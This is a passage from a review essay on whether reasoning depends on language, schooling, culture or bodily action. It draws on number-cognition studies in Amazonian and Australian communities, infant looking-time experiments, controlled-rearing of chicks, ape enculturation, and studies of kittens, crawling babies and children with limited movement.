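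The result for hidden sets is solid. Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports a retest of 14 other Pirahã adults, who also got 24 of 56 right when the sets were hidden but only 32 with the spools in view. Frank and colleagues had suspected that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface, but that cannot explain the retest, which used spools on a table. Everett looked for the cause in differences between villages. It is therefore still uncertain how well the Pirahã can pair off large sets that they can see.

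The Munduruku, another Amazonian people, have expressions for numbers up to five but seem to use them loosely. According to da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, Munduruku speakers can compare large quantities approximately but do worse on exact tasks as the sets get larger. Results like these are hard to attribute to number words alone, because an Amazonian village also differs from Boston in schooling, trade and familiarity with tests.

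In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) avoided much of this problem by comparing people within one society. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, have words for numbers up to 100, but adults vary greatly in how far they can count. Half of the 30 adults in the study could count to somewhere between six and 20, and the other half to at least 40. The experimenter laid out a row of objects, and the participant had to lay out the same number in a row at right angles to it, which makes it difficult to pair the objects one by one. Participants were exact only within their own counting range. According to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, a person who can count to ten, for example, begins to make mistakes at eight or nine, and one who can count to 15 begins at 13 or 14.

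People who can count further have probably had more schooling. Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, found that Tsimane' children's counting was related to schooling, and that 59 percent of the children named numbers better in Spanish, although only 4 percent spoke it well. Schooling could make people better at matching in general, but it would not explain why each person's errors begin so close to the limit of their own count. That makes Pitt and colleagues' result the best evidence that number words themselves matter. Memorising the words is not enough, though, because Boni and colleagues also found that children who could recite the list still took time to learn to hand over exactly the number of tokens someone asked for.

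The Awetý of Brazil have twenty number expressions, though an earlier description put the total at no more than ten. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues found that 12 Awetý speakers did about as well on nonverbal number tasks up to 20 as 12 Portuguese speakers, although none of the Awetý had gone to school outside their own community. A fairly short list of numbers therefore seems to be enough for tasks within its range, but larger numbers were not tested.

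Researchers can also temporarily interfere with people's use of number words. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) asked 35 English-speaking adults to repeat a radio news broadcast aloud while they matched spools with balloons. When the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a cup, the adults made errors like those of the Pirahã, which suggests that they were estimating. When the experimenter laid the spools in a row and then hid them, the English speakers did almost as well as when the row stayed in view, whereas the Pirahã did far worse. People who grow up with numbers may have other ways of remembering a row, or repeating the news may not have blocked number words completely.

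### Counters on a mat in Australia

Some Australian evidence appears to contradict this. In *Numerical thought with and without words* (2008), Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues argue that children who speak only Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa have the same number concepts as English speakers. Warlpiri has very few number words. Anindilyakwa has names for numbers up to 20, but the community does not formally teach them until adolescence.

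Butterworth and Reeve tested memory for number in 45 children aged four to seven, 13 of whom spoke English. An experimenter put up to nine counters on a mat, covered them after four seconds and asked the child to make another mat look the same. The English speakers and the children from the two remote communities did about equally well. The youngest children from the remote communities usually rebuilt the pattern of the counters, although the demonstrations had shown that they did not need to, while the English speakers rarely did. Butterworth, Reeve and Reynolds (2011), in *Using mental representations of space when words are unavailable*, found that speakers of the two Australian languages were more accurate at nonverbal addition when they used such spatial strategies.

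Equal scores can show whether number words help only if the children who had those words used them successfully. Frank and colleagues object that the English speakers also did badly, with fewer than half answering correctly on problems as simple as 3 + 1. The figures for the counters support this objection. Nine of the 13 English-speaking children gave only one correct answer between them on large scattered sets, an average of 0.11. All the English speakers were only four or five years old.

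The older children in the remote communities are better evidence for Butterworth and Reeve's view. Ten of the 17 six- and seven-year-olds averaged about ten correct answers each, twice as many as those nine English speakers. The researchers considered the possibility that some of these children relied less on patterns because they had picked up English counting. Still, people can get the right number without a word for it by rebuilding a pattern. This works for counters on a mat but not for spools in a cup, where there is no pattern to remember, so the Australian and Amazonian results are less opposed than they appear.

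### What a year of school adds to IQ

Children with higher IQs tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison of early and late leavers exaggerates the effect of schooling on IQ. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies with one of three designs that reduce this problem.

| Comparison | IQ points for each extra year |
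|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling, allowing for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The average across all the studies was 3.4 points, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Studies of cut-off dates test children who are still at school and may have practised similar material that week. Many of the other studies test adults years later, so their lower figures are a better guide to what lasts. But all three designs link more schooling to higher scores, and together they make it very likely that schooling raises scores.

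The estimate of 3.4 points per year comes from studies that measured the effect of somewhat more schooling among people who already had plenty, and the effects of successive years may not be additive. Multiplying it by twelve would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the effect of having no schooling. A higher total score also does not mean that people reason better about everything. Ritchie, Bates and Deary examined this in 2015 with Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took several more at about 70. A model in which education improved scores on particular tests separately fitted the data better than one in which it raised a general ability behind all of them.

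### Sorting cards and herding goats

Executive function is the ability to control one's own attention and behaviour, for example by keeping something in mind or switching to a new rule. In a common test, a child sorts cards by colour and is then asked to sort them by shape. In Britain or America, almost all three-year-olds keep sorting by colour and almost all five-year-olds switch, so psychologists have often treated switching as a sign that the front of the brain is maturing.

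Kroupin and colleagues gave this test and others to 76 children in Britain, 73 Tsimane' children who attended school but often shared no language with their teachers, and 134 children from the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. About half of the Kunene children went to good schools and half had no schooling. Among children over ten, six of 31 Tsimane' and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children kept to the old rule, compared with one of 41 schooled Kunene children and none of the British children. At least 90 percent of each group had passed a check that they understood that rule.

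The test must partly measure something more specific than control over attention, such as practice with arbitrary rules that change for no apparent reason. If the seven Kunene children who failed had less control over their attention than a British five-year-old, they would have great difficulty in daily life, but ten-year-olds in Kunene routinely look after livestock and younger siblings. An earlier study of unschooled Kpelle adults in Liberia had a similar result. All of them sorted a set of cards by one feature, but 35 percent did not go on to sort them by a second.

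School is the most likely source of this practice, but the Kunene children were not randomly assigned to school, and families who send their children may differ from those who do not. Kroupin and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity with being tested does not fully explain the low scores. Many children with little or no good schooling could not repeat even two words in reverse order after up to four explanations with examples, so changing the story used to present the task would probably not have been enough for them to succeed.

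Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed these data and found that scores also rose with age among children who had never been to school, so the tests cannot measure only schooling. Among the schooled Kunene and Tsimane' children, those with higher scores tended to do better in mathematics and reading. After Niebaum controlled for years of schooling, 17 of 18 such associations were still positive, though only six were statistically significant. In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026), Kroupin, Davis and colleagues accept that executive function may be partly universal and partly cultural. They suggest that the card test and school mathematics may overlap because both require manipulating arbitrary rules.

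A test score can therefore rise for at least three reasons. The person may have learned to accept the terms of an odd question, as with the white bears, even though they could already make the inference. They may have learned a method, such as counting, that lets them solve problems they could not solve before. Or they may have improved a skill that helps with many kinds of problem, which is hard to show because the tests resemble schoolwork. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the wording, teach the method briefly, or test the person on an unrelated task.

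Kroupin and colleagues illustrate the last point by imagining a psychologist from the Himba, one of the peoples in their Kunene sample, who tests Boston children by having them guide a small herd through a day's grazing. The children would do very badly, and their scores would improve with practice. No study has related scores on the standard tests to how well people manage in places without schools, so researchers don't know whether a Kunene child who learns to re-sort cards also gets better at herding goats.

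## What infants, apes and animals reared apart can do

Researchers study how much reasoning exists before or without human culture by testing learners who have had little or none of it, such as babies, apes, and chicks that spend their first days in an almost empty chamber.

### What looking times measure

Babies cannot answer questions, so researchers often measure how long they look at things. In a common experiment, a baby watches an event that ends in one of two ways. An observer times how long the baby looks at the ending, and stops when the baby has looked away for two seconds. If babies look longer on average at one ending, they can evidently tell the two apart. If that ending is also the one an adult would find odd, researchers usually conclude that the babies had expected the other. *Infants anticipate probabilistic but not deterministic outcomes* (2016) calls this method the "methodological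 rock" on which knowledge of infant cognition rests.

It is debatable whether looking times show what babies expect. Babies also look longer at things that are bigger or brighter, and they sometimes prefer a familiar sight to a new one. Researchers who would accept a preference in either direction as support for their hypothesis are more likely to get a positive result by chance. Samples also tend to be small because many babies cry or fall asleep.

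Two famous findings about infants have failed when larger teams repeated them. The first was that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that gets in its way. In *Infants’ social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 37 laboratories tested this, and 49 percent of the babies who saw one character help and another hinder chose the helper. The second was that two-year-olds look in advance to where a person with a mistaken belief will reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 children, with two of the original researchers taking part. Even when the task did not involve a mistaken belief, only about half the children looked to the right place, so the test could not show whether they understood mistaken beliefs. Neither failure counts directly against the studies of number, probability and logic below, but both are reasons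 to ask who has repeated those studies.

### Number in the first days of life

Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested babies who were two days old on average. Sixteen babies each heard two minutes of syllables in groups, always four to a group or always 12. The sounds continued while the babies saw pictures of four or 12 coloured shapes with faces. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer at the pictures that matched the sounds in number. Fifteen of another 16 babies did the same with six and 18. If babies looked at random, at least 15 of 16 would prefer the match in only about one in 4,000 experiments. With four and eight, which are closer together, only 11 of 16 preferred the match.

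The researchers made the syllables longer in the groups of four so that these lasted as long as the groups of 12. Pictures of 12 shapes covered more of the screen than pictures of four, but half the babies had heard groups of four and half had heard groups of 12, so a preference for fuller pictures would have cancelled out. The sounds and the matching pictures seem to have had nothing in common except their number.

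Three of the same researchers helped to repeat the experiment. In Coubart, Izard and colleagues (2014), *Dissociation between small and large numerosities in newborn infants*, 13 of 16 newborns preferred the picture that matched the sounds when the numbers were four and 12. Newborns also succeeded with three and nine, but failed with two and three and with two and six. A different laboratory got the opposite preference. In Anobile, Morrone and colleagues (2021), *Typical Crossmodal Numerosity Perception in Preterm Newborns*, which also used four and 12, groups of 12 premature and 12 full-term babies both looked longer at the picture that did not match. A reversed preference would still mean that the babies had connected the sounds with the pictures. The usual explanation for a reversal is that babies turn to what is new once they have had enough of what is familiar, but that doesn't fit well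 here because these babies had listened for no longer than Coubart's.

Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, examined the spread of statistically significant p-values across the published experiments, since a real effect produces many very small p-values and lucky results do not. The spread suggested that infants can distinguish small numbers from each other and large numbers from each other, although the evidence for large numbers was weaker. Newborns probably have a rough sense of number too, but the size of the effect and even its direction are unsettled.

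This sense would be little help with the seven hidden pebbles. A newborn who needs a ratio of three to one could tell seven from 21, but not reliably from 14. *Crossing the Boundary* describes experiments in which older babies, aged 10 to 12 months, watched crackers go into two containers and then crawled to one of them. They reliably chose two or three crackers over one, but chose at random between one and four. Four seems to be too many for them to track individually, and it is unclear why they do not estimate instead.

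### A lottery for one-year-olds

Téglás, Girotto and colleagues (2007), in *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months*, came closer to testing whether infants reason about quantities rather than only notice them. They showed 12-month-olds a film of a simple lottery, in which three identical objects and one different one bounced about in a container with an opening at the bottom. After 13 seconds a screen hid the container, and one object dropped out. The babies had never seen the lottery produce this kind of result, so they could not have learned from experience which object usually came out.

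The babies looked longer when the odd object fell out than when one of the three identical objects did. The odd object may have been more eye-catching, so the researchers showed another 20 babies a film in which a bar held the three identical objects away from the opening. These babies looked longer when one of the three got out, which the bar should have made impossible.

| Average looking time | One of the three identical objects comes out | The odd one comes out |
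|---|---|---|
| No bar | 9.3 seconds (likely) | 12.6 seconds (unlikely) |
| Bar holds back the three | 14.3 seconds (impossible) | 12.1 seconds (certain) |

The preference switched from one object to the other, so a liking for either object cannot explain it. The experiment is well made on its own terms, but it had only 20 babies in each version. Later researchers have mostly tried variations on it, with mixed results. According to Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events*, 12-month-olds in one such study succeeded with three objects against one but failed with 12 against four, although the odds are the same. Yeung and colleagues showed 19 babies aged 8 to 11 months a ball, for example a red one, coming out of a box that held only red balls, half red balls or none. The babies looked for about the same total time in all three cases, even the impossible one,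 but they looked more at the ball and its box when the draw was impossible.

*Expecting the Unexpected*, a study from 2024, includes a version with infants aged 12 to 17 months, who looked longer at an unlikely draw than at a likely one by about a third of a standard deviation. An experiment with 20 babies would often miss an effect of that size.

Getting infants to act on probabilities has proved harder. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (2020) drew one plastic egg from each of two boxes and let the child choose one without seeing either. Blue eggs contained a toy. Nine of the 12 eggs in one box were blue, compared with 16 of the 64 in the other. Half of the 34 infants chose the egg from the better box, as expected from guessing. But only 18 of 31 chose correctly when one box held only blue eggs and the other only white,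 so the infants may not have wanted a blue egg or followed the game. Infants had succeeded in an earlier study with lollipops, but the parents holding the infants could see the jars and might have influenced their choices. In the 2020 experiment, the parents wore opaque glasses.

The three- and four-year-olds in the same experiment mostly chose correctly when the outcome was certain, and guessed when they had to compare proportions. Téglás's babies therefore probably had an expectation about a few objects they could keep track of, rather than a general grasp of probability, which children would then have to lose as they got older.

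### Working out what is in the cup

In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues tested whether infants aged 12 and 19 months reason by elimination. They showed the infants films in which an umbrella and a doll with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them, with only its top showing above the rim. The screen then drops to reveal the umbrella, so the doll must be in the cup. In half the films, the cup turns out to hold an umbrella instead. The 19-month-olds looked at this ending for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds when the cup held the doll. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds, respectively.

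Babies might have looked longer simply because they saw an umbrella twice in a row. In another version, the cup kept its contents hidden, and the impossible ending showed two different objects coming out from behind the screen one after the other. Babies again looked longer at the impossible ending. At the moment when they could first work out the answer, their pupils widened more than in a film where they had watched the cup pick up its object, which suggests greater mental effort. They also shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup more often, in 71 percent of trials compared with 50.

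Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, offered a simpler explanation. In their account, a baby remembers that there was one umbrella and one doll. Once the umbrella turns up, the baby matches the doll, whose location is unknown, to the cup, whose contents are unknown, without having to consider and rule out that the cup holds the umbrella. Jasbi and colleagues also pointed out that the result for gaze shifts was not significant in the 12-month-olds alone, and asked for experiments in which researchers commit to their predictions in advance.

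*The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) describes tasks that this kind of matching cannot solve. In one, an experimenter hides a single toy in one of two cups and shows the child that one cup is empty. Infants of 15 months failed to use the clue, 17-month-olds had some success, and 20-month-olds did well. The pattern by age was the same in a second task, about which object makes a machine work. When Josep Call gave chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos the two-cup problem with food, they chose nearly perfectly from the first trial. Apes have no words for "or" and "not", so those words cannot be necessary for solving the problem.

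Even the two-cup task may not require the whole inference. A child or animal that finds the first cup empty might try the second because it is the only one left, without being any surer that it holds the toy. Feiman and colleagues describe an experiment in which dogs and children looked for an object behind three screens. After finding nothing behind two of them, five-year-olds hurried to the third, while dogs slowed down, as if they were becoming less confident that the object was behind any screen.

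Other experiments suggest that infants can reason logically. Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020), in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, showed 14-month-olds a hand that always picked a toy car rather than a ball. Both toys then went behind covers that left only their identical tops visible. The ball briefly came out, so the babies could locate the car only by inference. They looked longer when the hand then grasped the ball than when it grasped the car. In a control film, however, they looked much longer at the other ending, and the researchers explained this only afterwards. Wang and Cesana-Arlotti (2025), in *Core Logic*, report preregistered experiments in which 14-month-olds combined the possible results of a chance event with what a sensible person would do. Object tracking is a less likely explanation for that, but a replication by a laboratory with no stake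 in the question would be stronger evidence than another success from the same researchers.

Much of this argument is about the form of the babies' inference. Even on the simpler account, a baby concludes that the doll is in the cup without having seen it there, which Feiman and colleagues call a genuine inference. One-year-olds therefore quite likely draw some conclusions that go beyond what they have seen, whether or not they use anything like "or" and "not" to do so. Whether this ability depends on language is a separate question. The Sector's *Toddlers learn to reason logically before they learn to speak* (2023) reports that 19-month-olds who hear two languages show the same signs of reasoning by elimination as those who hear one, and the lead researcher concludes that the ability does not depend on linguistic knowledge. But both groups had heard speech since birth, so the comparison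 is weak evidence of what children could do without language.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers can deliberately limit a chick's experience, which they can't do with a baby. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent, so researchers can move it straight after hatching into a chamber where screens show it a single object. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it. Researchers can then show the object from a new angle on one screen and a different object on another, and record which one the chick stays near.

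According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), chicks that have seen only one object can recognise it from new viewpoints, pick it out from a background, and keep track of it when it goes out of sight. Engineers usually train a vision program on thousands or millions of labelled pictures. The comparison is unfair to the programs in one respect, because a chick sees its one object for days from many slightly different positions.

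A fairer comparison gives both learners the same input. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained neural networks on the images a chick moving through it would see. The networks, too, learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak and Lee (2023) made the test more demanding by putting artificial agents in the virtual chamber, where they had to move and choose for themselves. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with a built-in motive instead of an assigned task. Like chicks, they learned to stay near the object. But almost all the chicks recognised it from new angles, while the agents tended to recognise it only from the angles they had seen.

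The difference in Pak and Lee's experiment must come from the learner, since the surroundings matched. A chick starts life with a brain that evolution has shaped, and it may also have a better way of learning, but the experiment cannot separate the two. It does show that the same experience can lead to different abilities, so a model and a person need not develop alike just because they learn from the same source. The experiment is less direct evidence about human reasoning, because recognising a shape from behind is very different from working through a syllogism, and human babies are far more helpless at birth than chicks.

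### Toddlers, apes and the immersion problem

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. The children did much better on the social problems, and were furthest ahead in learning a solution by watching someone else. Whatever gave them this advantage was in place before they were old enough for school.

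Tomasello takes this as a sign that people are born with a special aptitude for learning from others. But the demonstrator was human, and the children, unlike the apes, had spent more than two years learning from humans. If Heyes is right that people learn how to copy, those two years could explain much of the gap. Testing younger children would only partly solve this problem. Berio and Moore (2023), in *Great ape enculturation studies*, point out that parents in Western countries often imitate their babies during the first year, which may teach the babies to imitate.

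No human group lacks culture, and babies are surrounded by it from birth, so nobody can compare people who have culture with people who don't. Berio and Moore call this the immersion problem. Even an ability found in every human group may not be innate, because a useful practice may have spread to all of them. Newborns have had the least exposure to culture, but they can do so little that their behaviour is easy to misread. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, and many psychologists took this to show that people are born able to imitate. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues found that newborns were just as likely to respond to an adult's gesture with a different one as with one that matched.

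Berio and Moore suggest studying apes raised among people as a partial solution to the problem. Wild apes of the same species show what the animals do without human culture. If an ape raised among people acquires some human ability, our ancestors may have acquired it through a change in upbringing, without new genes. If the ape fails where a child in similar surroundings succeeds, a biological difference becomes more likely. Berio and Moore acknowledge that the first inference has a gap, because people may have evolved to learn easily what an ape can learn only with a great deal of help.

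### What apes gained from living with people

The evidence on these apes has a poor reputation, and for good reason. There are very few of them, early critics suspected the apes of copying their keepers without understanding, and some keepers made claims that nobody could check. A 2011 video appears to show the gorilla Koko reading descriptions of ways to enlarge her family, though no credible evidence suggests she could read them. By 2017, no scientifically funded project of this kind seemed to remain. Berio and Moore therefore rely on studies that they consider carefully controlled.

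The best of these cases concern number, and involve training more than a human upbringing. Sheba, a chimpanzee in Sarah Boysen's laboratory, learned to match sweets first to cards with magnets on them and then to written numerals. After she had done such tasks for two and a half years, experimenters hid oranges in three places, and she chose the numerals for the right quantities without any training in that game. She also added small numbers without being taught to. On a test of choosing the larger of two numerals, she did much better than two other chimpanzees, Darrell and Kermit. Darrell caught up after more training with numbers, which makes it unlikely that Sheba was just an exceptional animal, although this evidence comes from only two chimpanzees.

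In another of Boysen's experiments, a chimpanzee points to one of two amounts of food and receives the other, so it should point to the smaller. Chimpanzees find this very hard when they can see real food, but they managed it when numerals they had learned replaced the food. The numerals added no information about the quantities, but they seem to have made it easier to resist the larger one. This fits the view that symbols help with thinking as well as with passing on information, and it cannot be an effect of spoken language.

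Apes raised by people also show gains in social learning. Zoo apes tend to copy the result of an action in their own way, whereas children copy the movements as well. Several reports describe chimpanzees raised by people imitating more closely, and another team trained four captive chimpanzees to reproduce actions. Apes that have lived with people also follow a pointing finger well, which zoo apes often fail to do. Zoo apes do better when they have more time before choosing, so some of their failures are probably lapses of attention. Berio and Moore think that growing up with people teaches an ape to look to others for information, and that Heyes has the stronger argument about imitation and pointing. If they are right, Herrmann's experiment overstates the inborn difference in social learning, but it is hard to say by how much because few apes raised by people have taken comparable tests.

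Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with a board of symbols by being present while people trained his mother. He used perhaps 30 or 40 of the symbols each day and understood spoken English about as well as a child of two and a half. When told to put the tomato in the oil, he did so, and when told to put some oil in the tomato, he poured oil into the bowl that held the tomato. But when asked to fetch the tomato and the oil, he usually brought only one. His grammar stopped improving at about the level where a child's starts to improve rapidly. Years of cultural input gave Kanzi abilities that no wild bonobo has shown, but a child given much the same input would have learned to speak in full sentences.

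## Learning by acting and learning by watching

Kanzi, Sheba and the Nicaraguan homesigners could all move about and handle things, so their results show what culture adds to physical interaction, but not whether a learner could do without that interaction. To find out, researchers have tried to give two learners the same view of the world while letting only one of them act.

### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

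In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness, while the other rode in a small gondola without touching the floor. Bars and a chain made the gondola follow the walking kitten's movements, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way. After an average of about 30 hours in the drum, the kittens were tested on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly beneath one half and far below the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side. The kittens that had ridden chose the deep side about half the time, but they caught up within days once they could run about in the light.

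Held concluded that animals must move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. The claim that they must act in order to see is stronger. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises the possibility that both kittens saw exactly the same thing, and that the passenger only lacked the chance to connect what it saw with its leg movements.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later avoided the deep side when it looked with the eye it had used for walking, but not when it looked with the other. General timidity cannot explain this, since the same kitten both passed and failed. But a kitten may pay less attention while it rides. Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and one team suspected that the passengers had been bored.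 The team let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. None of these kittens could walk during the sessions, yet they learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Kittens that had similar light but less to attend to did not learn this. If that result is right, a kitten can learn about depth by watching if it watches closely.

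Held also had adults look at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything to one side. They learned to correct for the shift when they moved the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. Here too, several later teams found no such difference, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. One explanation is that people notice a mismatch between where they see the hand and where they feel it, and can learn from this mismatch whoever moves the hand.

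### Crawling babies and steep drops

Babies start to crawl at different ages, so researchers can compare crawlers with non-crawlers of the same age. Mothers say that new crawlers would plunge off a bed or down a staircase if nobody stopped them, but learn to avoid drops within two to four weeks. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) rules out an inability to see depth as the reason new crawlers don't avoid drops. Six-month-olds who do not crawl stretch out their arms when someone lowers them towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, but not over the deep side, where they land happily on their bellies.

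In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), Campos and colleagues reported that among babies of the same age, those with more experience of moving about were warier of heights, and that practice in a wheeled baby walker also produced wariness. But early crawlers might be warier because they are more advanced in general. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013), Dahl and colleagues addressed this by taking babies who could not yet crawl and randomly choosing which of them would drive a small motorised cart with a joystick. Afterwards, the drivers' hearts sped up more over the deep side than over the shallow side, and this difference was larger than in babies who had not driven. Because the babies were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that moving oneself affects wariness.

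Anderson and colleagues explain babies' wariness of drops by how they use what they see at the edges of their vision. When a person moves, the scene streams past there, and babies who move themselves come to rely on this stream to keep their balance. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surfaces are far away, so the stream almost stops and the baby feels unsteady. To measure this reliance, the researchers sat babies in a little room with sliding side walls and recorded how much they swayed. Drivers swayed more than the other babies, and the drivers who swayed most showed the greatest change in heart rate. Some babies who had never driven or crawled also swayed a lot and showed signs of wariness, so there must be other ways to acquire it.

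Researchers disagree about whether these babies are afraid. According to *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, babies avoid a drop because they can tell that their bodies can't manage it. The Society for Research in Child Development describes an experiment with an adjustable cliff and no glass, where an experimenter caught any baby who began to fall. Experienced crawlers refused drops that were too big for them, but babies who had only just learned to walk tried to walk off a 90-centimetre drop. If crawling had taught them that heights are dangerous, they should have avoided the drop when walking too. Acting taught these babies something closer to a skill than to a general conclusion about cliffs.

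Finding a hidden toy involves more reasoning. Babies of eight or nine months often keep searching for a toy where an adult first hid it, even after watching the adult move it to another hiding place. In an experiment with babies of eight and a half months, 76 percent of those with at least nine weeks' practice at crawling or using a walker searched in the right place after a three-second wait, compared with 13 percent of those who could not yet move around. Babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who could not move around, perhaps because the effort took all their attention. Seven babies with spina bifida, a condition that often delays crawling, found a toy on 14 percent of trials before they could crawl and 64 percent afterwards. But they were also older by then, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that crawling causes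 the improvement.

### Sticky mittens

Babies usually start reaching for and grasping toys between four and six months. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds an early start with soft, Velcro-covered mittens that toys stuck to. After practicing for ten minutes a day for two weeks, these babies reached for toys seven times in four minutes on average, compared with five times for untrained babies.

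Later results have been much less consistent. Libertus and Needham compared the mittens with a routine in which parents moved the toys about and touched them to the baby's hands. The time babies spent reaching and grasping rose from 12 to 30 percent with sticky mittens, and from 5 to 12 percent with the other routine. Both groups therefore reached about two and a half times their starting levels, but the mittens group had started well ahead. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) point out in *The sticky mittens paradigm* that several later papers reused the same babies, and they count only five independent data sets on reaching. Two showed an immediate gain, one showed more grasping two months later, and two showed no benefit. In one of the two that showed no benefit, babies with non-sticky mittens reached more than babies with sticky ones.

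Sticky mittens probably do little to improve babies' reaching. The best test so far is *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), run in Sweden. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data, then randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds to sticky mittens, to watching a parent move the toys, or to no training, and tracked the babies' fingers with motion sensors. Over the two weeks, the average baby went from reaching in 2.5 of eight trials to reaching in 4, and the mittens made no difference. The mittens group trained for about 90 minutes instead of the intended 140, but the result was the same when the researchers counted only trained babies who had done at least an hour.

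Sticky mittens seem to have a clearer effect on how babies understand other people's reaching. In the usual test, an actor repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, and the toys then change places. If babies look longer when the actor reaches for the other toy than when the actor reaches for the same toy in its new place, they have apparently noticed which toy the actor wanted. Three-month-olds did so after 200 seconds of play with sticky mittens, but babies without the practice did not. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent samples with effects on how babies perceive other people's actions. *Infant action understanding* reports a similar gain after babies practised pulling things towards them with a cane, mainly among those who were less skilled at the start.

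In another mittens experiment, this one on reasoning about causes, babies of four and a half months watched one ball touch another and carry on moving. Only those who had worn sticky mittens, rather than ordinary ones, could detect the causal relation, and they did not extend this to new situations. In a separate study, babies who had practised reaching for one set of toys likewise failed to apply what they had learned to another set. These are small experiments based on looking times, and after what happened to the effect on reaching, they should also be repeated with registered predictions. Even if the results hold up, babies can sometimes understand an action without having done it themselves. *Goal representation in the infant brain* presents evidence from brain activity that infants can work out the goals of actions they could not perform.

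### Thinking with very little movement

If reasoning depended on moving around and handling things, people who have never been able to do much of either should reason badly. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 2 can sit but never walk, and most children with type 1 die before age two without treatment.

*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a review, describes a study by von Gontard and colleagues (2002) of 96 patients aged 6 to 18. Their intelligence was normal, and the 18 with type 1 did as well as the 20 with type 3, the mildest form in the study, in which people learn to walk. The adolescents scored higher than healthy adolescents. The survivors may not have been typical, because 128 of the 261 patients on the researchers' list had died. Some of the patients listed as type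 1 were also on the border with type 2. These limitations are less of a problem for the 58 patients with type 2, who also had normal scores. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports that among adults with the disease, those with less physical ability tended to have better control of their attention and behaviour.

*Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* provides some contrary evidence, describing two children with the severe form who had cognitive impairments. In such severe cases, however, the disease may affect the brain directly, and breathing problems may do further harm.

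Crawling seems to help babies find hidden toys, so any deficit would most likely appear in spatial problems. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* discusses three experiments on spatial language and thinking in young children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy. Rivière and Lécuyer found that toddlers with the disease did better than healthy toddlers at one difficult search for a hidden toy. Healthy toddlers improved when they wore weights on their arms, perhaps because the weights stopped them from grabbing at the first place that came to mind.

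These children are an imperfect test of the argument from action. Type 2 usually appears between 6 and 18 months, after more ordinary movement, and many patients can use their hands. Severe cerebral palsy can restrict movement from birth, but the brain damage that causes it can also affect thinking. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which the severity of the motor disability and the severity of the brain damage contributed separately to spatial difficulties. They also describe nine young adults with spina bifida who, when driven along a route, learned it more slowly than other people and drew poorer maps. Limited movement may therefore make it harder to find one's way, though there is much less evidence that it impairs reasoning in general.

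In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested five people born with no arms or very short ones. The five recognised and predicted other people's hand movements as well as anyone else did. They had never reached for a cup by hand, though several could do a great deal with their feet.

### Steering without walking

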